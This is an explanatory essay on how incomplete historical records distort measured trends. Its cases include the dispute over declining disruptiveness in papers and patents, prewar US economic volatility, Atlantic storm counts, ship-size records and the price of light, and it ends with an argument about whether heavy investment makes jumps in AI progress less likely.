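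It is hard to use HYDE's population maps to study what caused early technological change. Mishra and Tol found some evidence that people were more likely to invent agriculture in densely populated places, as Kremer's theory would suggest. But places where farming began early, such as parts of China, often have dense populations today. If HYDE projects recent settlement patterns into the past, those places will appear crowded before farming began, even if they were not.

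## Records that become more complete over time

Even a record consisting only of real documents can show a false trend if it becomes more complete over time. Lists of milestones can make invention seem to speed up because their compilers know recent centuries best. Old weather records have the same fault because they omit storms that nobody observed. If an archive instead always kept a fifth of the descriptions of new machines, a count of them would be too low every year but would still show how fast invention was growing.

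Better records can also make progress appear to slow down. When missing information raises the score that researchers calculate for each document, the average score falls as the records improve. This seems to explain at least part of a famous finding that science and technology are becoming less original. An error like this makes the past look more inventive than it was and the present look stagnant by comparison, so forecasters can more easily miss a real acceleration.

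In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Nature, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), Park and his colleagues reported that the average disruptiveness of this work had dropped by around 90%, to nearly zero. More than 300 media outlets covered the paper, and it came up in US congressional hearings.

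### How the CD index works

Park, Leahey and Funk measured disruptiveness with the CD (consolidation–disruption) index, which Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. A disruptive work is supposed to make its predecessors obsolete, so later researchers cite it without citing the older work it relied on. Later researchers tend to cite a consolidating work together with its predecessors because it builds on them.

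To score a paper, a researcher usually looks at what other people published in the next five years and counts:

- N_F, the later works that cite the paper but none of its references
- N_B, the later works that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- N_R, the later works that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The score is then

CD = (N_F − N_B) ÷ (N_F + N_B + N_R).

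The score runs from −1 for the most consolidating work to 1 for the most disruptive. Patents are scored the same way, using the earlier patents they cite.

Suppose 4 later works cite only the paper, 6 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references. The score is (4 − 6) ÷ 30, or about −0.07, which makes the paper very slightly consolidating.

Now suppose the paper's reference list is missing from the database. The data then don't show that six of the later works also cite its references, so those six count towards N_F. The 20 works that cite only the references drop out of the calculation. The score becomes (10 − 0) ÷ 10, or 1, so an ordinary paper looks as disruptive as the index allows. Any work with no recorded references scores 1 if at least one later work cites it within five years, and otherwise gets no score.

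A few such records can dominate the average, because most genuine scores are close to zero. If the true average is 0.05 and a tenth of the scored works have lost their references, the measured average is

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145.

| Share of works wrongly scored 1 | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.050 |

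If the share of faulty records falls from 10% to 2% over some decades, the measured average drops by more than half, even though research has not changed.

### The hidden records

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that this is largely what happened. They noticed that the 2023 paper's histograms of the scores had no bar for works scoring exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had silently dropped the highest values. The missing bars should have shown 972,161 papers (about 4% of those scored) and 142,362 patents (about 5%).

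The bug affected only those graphs. The averages over time still included the hidden works, which made up a larger share of all works in the early years. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They found the same for papers in several other databases, including PubMed, which covers medicine. But removing every work with the top score is a crude test, because it also removes any work that really was that disruptive.

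The critics therefore looked at how many references each work had. Their copy of the original data on papers, from the commercial database Web of Science, lacked this information, so they used SciSciNet, a free database with about 40 million scored papers. In SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The same was true of 78% of the patents with a score of 1 in Patents View, the patent database that the 2023 paper had used.

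The 2023 paper tried to account for changing citation habits with a regression, a statistical model that estimated the effect of the year after adjusting for factors such as the number of references. The model assumed that each extra reference changes the score by the same amount, but this fails at zero references, where the score jumps to 1. Holst and colleagues added a variable that equals one for works with no recorded references and zero for all others. With this variable included, the estimated decline shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers between 1944 and 2011, and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

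The indicator also raised the share of variation that the model explained, from 15% to 95% for papers and from 10% to 52% for patents. The increase for papers is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all scores of 1 in SciSciNet belong to works with no recorded references, and most other scores are close to zero. Knowing whether a paper has any recorded references is therefore almost enough to predict its score. The result shows how strongly works without recorded references affect the index, but not whether their records are wrong.

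The critics randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that had the top score of 1 and no recorded references, then looked up the original documents. Of these, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. At least in these samples, nearly all the top scores resulted from database errors.

### Shuffling the citations

Both sides also used computer simulations to check whether changes in the number of citations could have caused the decline. Suppose paper A cites paper B, and paper C cites paper D. If A and C appeared in the same year, and so did B and D, the program makes A cite D and C cite B instead. After many such swaps, every work gives and receives as many citations as before, but which work cites which is random.

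Holst and colleagues found that the average CD index fell almost as much in these shuffled networks as in the real data. They explain that a work with no recorded references still has none after the shuffling, so it keeps its score of 1. If those works become rarer over time, the average will fall even when people cite at random.

The 2023 paper had used the same simulations to argue the opposite. For each work, it subtracted the average score in ten shuffled networks from the real score, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.20 below the shuffled average and the standard deviation is 0.10, the result is −2. If the gap later shrinks to 0.15 and the standard deviation to 0.05, the result is −3. The real scores then seem to be falling further behind, although the gap has narrowed. Holst and colleagues found that the gap had indeed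 narrowed.

In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) object that shuffling leaves N_R almost unchanged, so the real and shuffled averages would move together anyway. Shuffling also preserves several other features of the network, they add, so the similarity doesn't show that missing references are the cause. This is a fair objection to the critics' inference, but it also implies that the index can fall because the number of citations changes, even if research is as original as ever.

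Park and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a version of the index that leaves out N_R. The real scores fell and the shuffled ones stayed flat. This result adds little, because hardly any later work in a shuffled network cites both a work and its references, so the shuffled score is close to 1 in every year. It would stay flat whatever had made the real scores fall, including missing references. Their other test, which is more informative, used the critics' regression with its indicator and also adjusted for each work's score in the shuffled networks. The scores of both papers and patents still fell.

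### The decline that remains

In their reply, Park and colleagues mainly argue that the decline remains under the critics' own method. When they applied the regression with the added indicator to their original data, the scores of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and those of patents by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. They also point out that the critics' regressions showed statistically significant declines, which the critics had not discussed.

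With millions of records, even a tiny change is likely to be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. Park and colleagues compare the decline of 0.082 with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel prizewinner's (0.131). A rise of that size would lift a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. But 0.082 is only 4% of the full scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Scores are so close together that a small change can move a paper past a large share of the others, which helps to explain why one side sees an almost flat line and the other sees a large decline.

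Park and colleagues also dropped every paper with no recorded references from SciSciNet and ranked the rest by disruptiveness. The average paper still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. By the same kind of measure, research team size grew by 28 points and international collaboration by 7. Four other measures of disruptiveness also fell in both SciSciNet and Web of Science. This is their best evidence that works with no recorded references can't account for the whole decline.

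They also object to the quality of SciSciNet. About 23% of its scored papers have a score of 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. One reason is that the critics included editorials, news items, book reviews and other pieces that seldom cite anything. The critics also included humanities papers, whose references are often in footnotes that databases record badly. The 2023 paper had left out both groups.

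Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. The 2023 study had excluded the other three for other reasons. The critics' check therefore shows that SciSciNet's records are poor, but it is not direct evidence about the 972,161 top-scoring papers in Web of Science. Some of those may also be missing their references, but we can't estimate how many from a sample drawn from a different database.

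For patents, this defence doesn't work, because both sides used Patents View. Park and colleagues instead argue that some important patents really cite no earlier patents, because the inventions were so new. Their examples include the patent behind *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the case in which the US Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and one for producing human growth hormone. Leaving out all such patents would remove some of the most disruptive inventions of the period. Yet only two of the 100 patents the critics looked up had no references, so keeping them all means counting many more errors than breakthroughs. The index alone can't separate errors from breakthroughs, since both score 1.

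### Patents cited before 1976

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, had already identified a likely source of these errors. The data behind the 2023 paper left out all citations to patents from before 1976. For example, US patent 4,181,011, issued in 1980, cites 13 patents published between 1958 and 1974, so it has no citations in the data. A patent from 2003 that cites 11 others, the oldest from 1987, has all its citations in the data. This cut-off, which statisticians call truncation, affects old patents far more than recent ones.

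| | Without citations to patents before 1976 | With all citations to US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Patents from 1976 with no recorded citations | 99% | under 2% |
| Patents from 1980 with no recorded citations | 38% | under 2% |
| Average CD index of patents from 1980 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Later patents cite fewer patents from before 1976, so the distortion shrinks and the average disruptiveness score falls. Macher and colleagues calculate that the truncation of records at 1976 explains 88% of the measured decline in patents' disruptiveness between 1980 and 2010.

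Macher and colleagues tested whether patents really became less disruptive in the 1980s by changing how far back the citation data went. If the decline was real, the steep fall should stay in the 1980s wherever the data began. But when they left out citations to patents from before 1986, the steep fall moved to the years after 1986, and when they used a cut-off of 1996, it moved to the years after 1996. Each time, the average then approached the one calculated from all the citations. The distortion was largest for mechanical inventions, which tend to cite older patents, and smallest for information technology.

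Truncation also casts doubt on the decline of 0.155 that remains in the critics' regression. The indicator identifies only patents that have lost all their citations, and many have probably lost just some. In the earlier example, with counts of 4, 6 and 20, suppose half the paper's references are missing. Four of the six works that cite both the paper and its references now seem to cite only the paper, and 12 of the 20 that cite only the references drop out. The score becomes (8 − 2) ÷ 18, or 0.33, which makes the paper look quite disruptive. The indicator doesn't identify the problem because the paper still has some recorded references.

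If truncation explains 88% of the original decline, from an average of 0.39 to nearly zero, the remaining decline is less than 0.05, under a third of Park and colleagues' 0.155. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues adjust for other changes in patenting and cover fewer kinds of technology. But Macher and colleagues' result is a better guide to what happened to patents, because they restored the missing citations, while Park and colleagues' regression adjusts for only some of the works that lost them.

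Papers may have a similar problem, since a database can hold only part of a paper's reference list. Park and colleagues adjust their estimate for papers by the number of references that Web of Science did not link to another record. This may remove some of the distortion, but it again assumes that each missing reference has the same effect.

A later change in the law distorted the patent data in the other direction. Under a 1999 act, the US patent office began publishing applications 18 months after inventors filed them, and later patents often cited the application instead of the granted patent. The 2023 paper counted only citations to granted patents, so it missed a growing number of citations and made recent patents look more disruptive than they were. After correcting for both problems, Macher and colleagues find that average disruptiveness declined slightly between 1980 and 2016 and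 was fairly stable from 2005.

They also report that the number of highly disruptive patents (scores above 0.75) more than doubled after 1980, and grew nearly twentyfold in information technology. But the total number of patents grew too. The rising count does not refute Park, Leahey and Funk, who claimed only that breakthroughs made up a shrinking share of a growing literature.

### When citation habits change

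Even perfect records would not make the CD index comparable across decades if the amount of research and the number of references keep growing. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls systematically as researchers produce more papers and patents, because more later works cite any given reference, which increases N_R. For example, a paper with N_F = 6, N_B = 4 and N_R = 20 scores 0.07. If N_R doubles to 40, the score falls to 0.04, even though citations to the paper itself have not changed. Longer reference lists also make it more likely that a later author will happen to cite both a paper and something it cites, which moves works from N_F to N_B.

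Unlike the objection about missing references, this one applies even to complete data, and to the papers that remain after Park and colleagues leave out those with no recorded references. They adjusted their regressions for the number of new works and the average number of references in each field and year, but whether this is enough depends on the model. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Petersen's team found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

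### The exchange in Nature

On 12 August 2026, Nature published the critique by Holst's team with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. The critics first submitted their work in 2023. Their 2024 title called dataset artefacts "the Hidden Drivers" of declining disruptiveness, but the published title is *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. The word "partially" leaves room for other causes, and "measured decline" leaves open whether science itself has become less disruptive.

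The announcement by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the critics' university, makes a stronger claim than the new title. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says there that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the team corrects the errors. He adds that this shows only that the 2023 result is not a reliable basis for judging, not that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the reply had refuted the criticism. It reports that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, and that more than 100 independent studies have found declining disruptiveness. How those studies measured disruptiveness matters more than how many there are, because those that use the CD index with similar databases can repeat the same error. INSEAD says that some of the studies use no citation data. These are better evidence because missing references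 can't affect them.

Both sides now accept that the plotting error hid the top-scoring works but that the averages always included them. They also agree that databases list no references for some works whose originals contain them. Both find that some decline in the index remains after the regression allows for works with no recorded references. For patents, their estimates of that decline are 0.16 and 0.155.

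For papers, the original researchers and their critics still disagree about how much of the original decline came from faulty records. The Economist reports that the critics reconstructed how the 2023 study used Web of Science and say their criticism holds there too, while Funk says they did the reconstruction incorrectly. Outsiders can't easily check, because Web of Science's owners did not let the original researchers share the data. Curry and Waltman take neither side, but they blame the closed data for much of the confusion. The critics have since posted another reply online.

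The two teams also disagree about whether to leave out works with no recorded references, and about what the remaining decline means. That decline could reflect less original research, more references per paper, or further gaps in the records. Other evidence that progress is slowing doesn't depend on the CD index. The Economist mentions that in 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues concluded from productivity figures that technological progress in many industries was becoming more expensive.

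Curry (October 2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as "not yet fully resolved" but saw signs of a possible compromise. Curry quoted Funk as saying that citations are useful for some purposes but are only a distant stand-in for the ideas and knowledge researchers hope to measure.

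## Ways to correct for poor historical records

Macher and colleagues could repair the patent data because the old patents still exist and list what they cite. Historians can seldom correct their records so easily. If nobody took a measurement at the time, a researcher can make the old and new figures comparable only indirectly, which always requires an assumption about the past. Economists, climate scientists and historians of technology have tried several ways to do this.

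### Making good data worse

Economists long believed that the American economy became much more stable after the Second World War. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Postwar Stability* (1989), the standard figures show national output falling by an average of 8% relative to its trend in the recessions of 1893 to 1927, but by only 4.4% in those since 1951. Many people credited governments, which had learned to use spending, taxes and interest rates against recessions. But statisticians had also become much better at measuring the economy, and the economist Christina Romer suspected that this explained a good deal of the apparent change.

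In *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data*, Romer tested the idea on unemployment. The modern figures come from a household survey that began in 1940. The standard figures for 1900 to 1930 come from Stanley Lebergott, who pieced them together from ten-yearly censuses, industry records and state reports. He estimated the labour force by drawing straight lines between censuses. For several large industries, he estimated employment from output, assuming that if output fell 5% below its trend, employment did too. He then subtracted employment from the labour force to get unemployment.

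Both steps tend to exaggerate recessions. Firms are slow to dismiss workers when sales fall, and some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work and so leave the labour force. Suppose 950 people in a labour force of 1,000 have jobs, and output falls 5% below trend. If firms cut 2.5% of jobs and five people give up looking, unemployment rises from 5% to 6.9%. Lebergott's method, applied to every industry, would give a rate of 9.8%.

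Nobody can now survey the households of 1910, so Romer recalculated unemployment after 1948 as if she had only one census a decade and had to fill in the other years as Lebergott did. She called this "turning good data into bad". She made five versions with different census years, because the choice of years might affect the result. She estimated employment from output only in construction, manufacturing and trade, and used the true figures for everything else.

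Lebergott's unemployment figures for 1900 to 1930 are about 50% more volatile than the true postwar figures, but only about 10% more volatile than the degraded postwar figures. The degraded figures also have slightly larger swings from peak to trough than Lebergott's. Unemployment still changed less from year to year after the war, but this reduction was only half as large as in the original data.

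Romer (1986), in *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?*, calculated a postwar index of industrial production in the same way as the prewar one, so that the two could be compared. The prewar index covered only about 40 products, with too many raw materials and half-finished goods, whose output swings more than that of industry as a whole. With both indexes calculated this way, less than half of the apparent postwar drop in volatility remained.

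This method requires knowing only how the old statisticians worked, not the truth about the past. But degraded data can't show whether a relationship those statisticians assumed has since changed. Lebergott assumed that employment follows output. If firms in 1900 did dismiss workers as fast as output fell, unemployment was as volatile then as he thought and has since become less so. Degrading the postwar figures would hide that improvement. *Romer revisited* (2007) finds a change of this kind in evidence on individual American men. A 1% fall in output went with a rise in unemployment of 0.65 percentage points in the 1890s, but only 0.32 in the 1960s.

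Attempts to correct bad data face the same difficulty. Romer measured how the degraded postwar figures differed from the true ones and used the relationship to correct Lebergott's series, which she called "unabashedly ad hoc". *Are Depression-Era Employment Swings Overstated?* (Lecznar, Romero and Sarte, 2012) extended her correction to the Great Depression. In Lebergott's series, unemployment rises from 3.2% in 1929 to 25.2% in 1933, while in the corrected series it rises from 5.9% to 19.2%. The correction relies on how workers and firms behaved in the much milder recessions after 1948, so it is least reliable for a slump as deep as the Depression.

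### Balke and Gordon's reply

Simon Kuznets, who produced the standard prewar estimates of total output, had good figures only for commodities, the output of farms, mines and factories. He assumed the rest of the economy rose and fell in proportion. Since the war, shops and transport have fluctuated less than factories, so Romer estimated the relationship between commodity output and total output from later, better-documented years and applied it to the earlier ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reports that this lowered the estimated average fall in output in the recessions of 1893 to 1927 from 8% to 4.8%, almost the same as after the war.

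Balke and Gordon (1989), in *The Estimation of Prewar Gross National Product*, objected that she had partly assumed her conclusion. She was asking whether the economy had changed, but estimating a relationship partly from postwar data presupposes that it hadn't. They used only prewar years and added new evidence, including railway records, which no earlier study of total output had used. These were nearly complete after 1890 because the government regulated the railways. For construction, Kuznets had filled the years between the 1869 and 1879 censuses with figures for nails, rails and lumber. Balke and Gordon replaced these with estimates from building permits and property assessments.

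The table shows the ratio of the size of swings in output around its trend from 1869 to 1908 to their size from 1954 to 1972. A ratio of 1 would mean that the economy had not become more stable.

| Estimate of prewar output | Prewar swings ÷ postwar swings |
|---|---|
| Standard figures | 1.72 |
| Romer | 1.24 |
| Balke and Gordon, eight main versions | 1.61 to 1.87 |
| Balke and Gordon, leaving out construction | 2.39 |
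| Balke and Gordon, using building materials instead of construction | 1.53 |

Balke and Gordon conclude that the traditional figures were about right on how much the economy calmed but wrong about particular booms. The early 1880s boom was smaller than economists had thought, and the early 1900s boom was larger. They also found that earlier researchers had adjusted for inflation with wholesale prices, which swung about twice as much as consumer prices. They still had no direct figures for trade, services or government. They tried to predict these from the sectors they could measure, using data from 1909 to 1928, but this explained essentially none of the variation.

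Later work has not settled the matter. In *The U.S. business cycle, 1867–2006*, Ritschl, Sarferaz and Uebele (2016) used 52 series that statisticians had compiled in the same way throughout, such as the output of particular goods, instead of estimates of total output. They then extracted the movement that the series shared. The postwar economy looks calmer than the economy before 1914 if they assume that the strength of each series' response to the business cycle stays constant over time. If they let that strength change gradually, the postwar economy looks about as volatile overall, though calmer in the 1960s and again after the mid-1980s.

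Dezhbakhsh and Levy (2026), in *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate*, argue that economists have the direction of the error wrong. Filling gaps with straight lines, like the smooth curves in the early population figures, should make the past look too stable, so the true difference between the prewar and postwar eras would be larger than the standard figures show. This is correct for a series filled in with straight lines, but unemployment is the difference between two series, the labour force and employment. Lebergott's straight lines made the labour force too smooth. Because the labour force and employment normally shrink together in a recession, holding the labour force steady makes the gap between them too wide. The argument also doesn't apply to Kuznets's figures for total output, which he estimated from commodities rather than with straight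 lines.

Romer gives strong evidence that the old methods exaggerated swings in unemployment and industrial production, because she shows them doing so on data where the true values are known. For total output, Balke and Gordon's estimate seems better, since it uses more prewar evidence and relies on fewer assumptions about the postwar economy. The economy probably did become steadier after the war, but by less than the original figures for unemployment and industry suggested.

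### Estimating what nobody saw

Satellites have covered the whole Atlantic since the 1960s. Before then, a tropical storm was usually recorded only if it reached land or a ship encountered it, or, from the 1940s, if an aircraft found it. The number of recorded storms has risen a great deal since 1878, but storms have also become more likely to be noticed.

Gabriel Vecchi and Thomas Knutson (2008), in *On Estimates of Historical North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, estimated how many storms were missing from the historical record. They laid the tracks of satellite-era storms over the recorded positions of ships in each earlier year, and counted a storm as missed that year if its strong winds would not have reached any ship or coast. For example, if observers on ships and coasts in 1890 would have detected nine of the twelve storms in a typical modern year, the 1890 record is probably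 missing about three.

The correction added a few storms a year in the late nineteenth century and fewer as shipping increased. The corrected number of storms still rose slightly between 1878 and 2006, but the rise could easily be due to chance. From 1900 to 2006, the corrected number rose by about 4.2 storms a year per century, which was statistically significant. Vecchi and Knutson warn that the trend from 1900 owes much to a quiet period between 1910 and 1930, and that the trend from 1878 depends on high numbers in the late 1800s, when the data are worst.

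The method assumes that the old storms resembled modern ones in path, size and duration. It also assumes that the surviving ship records show where observers were, and that captains didn't avoid storms they could see coming. It can also overcorrect if there were fewer storms in the past. If 1890 really had only eight storms, observers on the same ships and coasts would have missed about two, so adding the three they would have missed in a modern year would hide part of a real increase.

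Later studies have mostly strengthened the case that the recorded increase came from better observation. Landsea, Vecchi and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of Duration Thresholds on Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Counts*, found that nearly all of it consisted of storms lasting two days or less. The record shows fewer than one of these a year in the late nineteenth century and about five a year since 2000. Ships would easily have missed such brief storms far out at sea. When they left out the brief storms and corrected the number of longer ones, they found no significant trend. Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century*, applied a similar correction to hurricanes. They concluded that the increase since the 1970s was a recovery from an unusually quiet period, not part of a rise lasting more than a century.

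A historian of technology could similarly estimate how many of today's inventions a nineteenth-century patent office or trade journal would have recorded. The estimate would be less reliable than the one for storms, because inventors' reasons for publicising their work have changed while the physics of storms has not. Moser found, for example, that chemists turned from secrecy to patents.

### Putting a limit on the answer

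Sometimes a researcher can show that the missing data could not change the conclusion. Nobody has a full list of the world's largest ships before the *Great Eastern* of 1858, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses a list of the British navy's largest warships. It measures them in tons under an old rule that estimates a ship's capacity from its length and width. The warship record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship, measured 22,990 tons.

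Warships can stand in for all ships because the record for all ships can never be lower than the record for warships. The largest ship in 1855 was the *Persia*, a passenger liner, which AI Impacts calculates was only about 4% larger than the largest warship. The overall record was therefore at least as high as the naval record in 1637 and barely above it in 1855, so it can't have grown much faster than the naval record between those years. If a merchant ship from 1637 were discovered that was larger than any warship of the time but smaller than the *Persia*, the estimated growth up to 1855 would be slower and the *Great Eastern* would be even further ahead of the trend.

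The naval record grew by 0.43% a year on average. Allowing for the *Persia*'s extra 4%, the overall record grew by at most 0.44% a year. At that rate, going from the *Persia* to the *Great Eastern* would have taken about 395 years. It took three, so the ship was at least 390 years ahead of an exponential trend. AI Impacts compares the *Great Eastern* directly with the warships and gets a lead of 416 years by tonnage and 407 by weight. The lead is still about a century if the baseline includes only the years since 1832, when warships were growing unusually fast.

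This argument limits how fast ships could have grown on average, but it doesn't show the shape of the trend. The next table fits four shapes to the same two naval figures, for 1637 and 1855.

| Assumed pattern | Years needed to get from 3,853 to 22,990 tons | Lead of the *Great Eastern* |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage rises by the same amount each year | 1,790 | 1,787 years |
| Tonnage rises by the same percentage each year | 419 | 416 years |
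| 1 ÷ tonnage falls by the same amount each year | 118 | 115 years |
| 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls by the same amount each year | 14 | 11 years |

The last two rows are hyperbolas, curves that rise to infinity at a particular date. AI Impacts found that the one in the bottom row fits the warships well. Multiplied by a trillion to give manageable numbers, 1 ÷ tonnage³ was 284 in 1637 and 17.5 in 1855, a fall of about 1.22 a year. At that pace it would reach zero, which means a ship of infinite size, about 14 years later, in 1869. The figure for the *Great Eastern* is 0.08, which is almost zero, so the ship represented about 14 years of progress beyond 1855. It arrived only three years after 1855, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. The same calculation using weight gives 13 years.

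No ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, because the curve allows any size at all by 1869. Even a million-ton ship would have had the same 11-year lead. The curve also forecasts badly. Fitted to the first two record-holding warships, those of 1637 and 1682, it predicts infinitely large ships by about 1773. Fitted to the later data, it predicts them by 1869, but in 1876 the largest warship on the list was still under 9,000 tons. The hyperbola does show that growth was speeding up, so 416 years is probably too high, but it is weak evidence that the *Great Eastern* was nearly on schedule.

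The limit also applies only to the largest ship of any kind. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists two earlier liners, the *Great Western* of 1838, at 1,340 gross tons (a different measure of capacity), and the *Great Britain* of 1845, at 3,270. If liners had kept growing at the same percentage rate, one would have reached the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915 gross tons in about 1859, a year before that ship was completed. But two ships are too few to establish a trend, and early liners could grow quickly because they were still catching up with warships. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage until 1901. That delay of about forty years also measures how far ahead the ship was, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the earlier trend. However, it may partly reflect the ship's commercial failure, which gave other owners little reason to build one as large.

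### Rebuilding the series

A complete record can also mislead if it tracks the wrong thing. Price indexes for lighting traditionally followed the cost of what people bought to make light, such as candles, kerosene and electricity, so they largely missed how much more light people got for their money as lamps improved.

William Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He collected figures on the brightness and fuel use of lamps from different periods. Where he had none, he took his own measurements, burning sesame oil in an ancient Roman lamp and measuring its brightness with a light meter. He then used fuel prices to calculate the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours (a lumen is a unit of light output). In the money of the day, that cost fell from about 40 cents in 1800 to about a tenth of a cent in 1992.

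The price of light fell more than 300-fold over the same period, but the traditional indexes showed it rising three- to fivefold. Nordhaus calculated that the indexes overstated the change in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600. A forecaster who trusted them would have thought that lighting hardly improved for two centuries, and mistaken any modern fall in its cost for a break with the past. In the rebuilt series, the cost fell by an average of about 3% a year throughout the period.

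He later did the same for computing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) starts with clerks doing sums by hand and compares machines by the calculations they could perform, rather than by the price of their parts. Performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, and the price of a given amount of computing fell much faster than official statistics showed. Progress was modest until around the Second World War and then became extremely fast, so a series that begins with the electronic computer misses the acceleration.

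Rebuilding a series yields the most convincing results because it replaces assumptions with measurements, but it takes a lot of work and depends on what survives. Researchers can test an old lamp because it still burns as it did when it was new, but they cannot rerun an eighteenth-century workshop to see how much its workers produced. They must also choose a quantity that means the same thing throughout the series. A lumen-hour from a smoky oil lamp is less useful than one from a steady electric bulb, so even the rebuilt lighting series probably understates progress. For computing, the highest and lowest estimates differ about 45-fold because clerks and modern computers do very different work. A series built from a few devices per era also still has long gaps.

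### How much would have to be missing?

A forecaster who has no time for these corrections can instead ask how much the record would have to have missed for the present to look ordinary.

Suppose a chronicle lists six important inventions a year in some past period and fifteen a year today. If inventors were just as productive then, the chronicle must have missed nine of every fifteen, or 60%. The next step is to compare that figure with separate evidence of how complete the chronicle is. If another source suggests that a fifth of the past inventions are missing, the true past figure is about 7.5 a year, and today's is still twice as high. If it suggests that anywhere from 40% to 70% are missing, the chronicle can't show whether productivity has changed.

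Balke and Gordon (1986) made this calculation for the American economy in *The Estimation of Prewar GNP Volatility, 1869-1938*. With the trend measure they used then, prewar output swung 2.3 times as much as postwar output in the standard figures. For the two periods to have been equally calm, the true prewar swings would have to be 43% (1 ÷ 2.3) of the recorded ones. Their own estimates ranged from 75% to 95%. In the 1989 table above, the standard ratio is only 1.72, so true swings of 58% would be enough. Romer's estimate is 72%, so even in that series output was somewhat steadier after the war.

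The early population figures fail the same test. Raising Kremer's figure for the year 1 by 36% removes the early acceleration, and published estimates differ by far more.

Missing records could not plausibly explain how far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of the trend in ship size. For it to have been no more than ten years ahead, the record for all ships would have to have been growing by about 14% a year. Counting back from the *Persia* at that rate, the largest ship in the world in 1850 would have been about 2,000 tons, but the navy had launched one of 3,104 tons in 1839, and finding a missing merchant ship would not change that. The only other possibility is a burst of unrecorded building between 1855 and 1858. At the old rate, ten years of progress is a gain of about 4.5%, so avoiding any jump of more than ten years would have required about forty ships in three years, each slightly larger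 than the last.

Researchers should first estimate how large an error in the records would change their conclusion, and then look for evidence of an error that large. It is much harder to find a reason why old records would be missing 60% of entries than a reason why they might be incomplete. The error also has to be of the right kind. Filling in missing entries would not have revealed that the price of light was falling, because the problem was what the price indexes measured. People who argue that the present is ordinary should likewise ask how much the record would have to exaggerate past progress for the present to be unusual. The exaggeration can be large when the record relies on inventors' claims, such as Whitney's about his own cotton gin.

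## Whether lower investment made past progress more uneven

Small groups with little money made many of the advances in the historical record, whereas large companies now compete to build AI. If small efforts tend to advance in leaps and large ones steadily, even an accurate record will make a leap in AI look more likely than it is.

### The effort argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion in which Christiano, Ngo and colleagues debated how abruptly AI would advance. Sempere had objected that the participants kept mentioning a chance of about 5%, when 24% of the technologies in Sempere's own survey had a big jump. Shah replied that 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history, but that a jump just as AI reaches human level was much less likely. One of Shah's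 reasons was the amount of work going into AI. Spelled out, the argument is:

- When many people try hard to improve a metric, they find most of the easy improvements soon after these become possible, so few are left for somebody to find all at once.
- Few people were trying to improve many of the metrics in the historical record.
- Many people have worked on AI for decades, and their number is growing.
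- A jump is therefore less likely in AI than the historical record suggests.

Suppose that every year, better tools and materials make one new 10% improvement possible. In a crowded field, somebody makes each improvement within the year, and the metric grows by 10% a year. In a neglected field, twenty years pass before anyone looks for improvements, and then one inventor makes all twenty together. The metric stays flat and then rises 6.7-fold at once, to the same level that the crowded field reached gradually.

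Luck also matters less in a large field. If a field averages four improvements a decade and they arrive independently, the number typically varies by about two either way, or 50%. If it averages 400, the number varies by about 20, or 5%. Progress is smoother in the larger field only if the improvements are of similar size. A single discovery that advances the technology more than the other 399 combined will cause a leap however many people work in the field.

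Research can be neglected even in a large industry. Shah's best example is the printing press. Shah estimates that when Gutenberg invented it, Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, which at six months each took about 25,000 person-years of labour. Presumably far less labour went into finding a better way to copy books. Shah sees the same pattern in machine translation, where spending on research is tiny compared with spending on translation.

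The guess about printing is plausible, but nobody counted how many people were experimenting with ways to copy text in the 1430s. It is also unclear whose work such a count should include. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that water-powered mills, a thirteenth-century invention, had already made paper cheap. The people who built and improved those mills weren't trying to print books, but Gutenberg's press would have been much less useful without their work.

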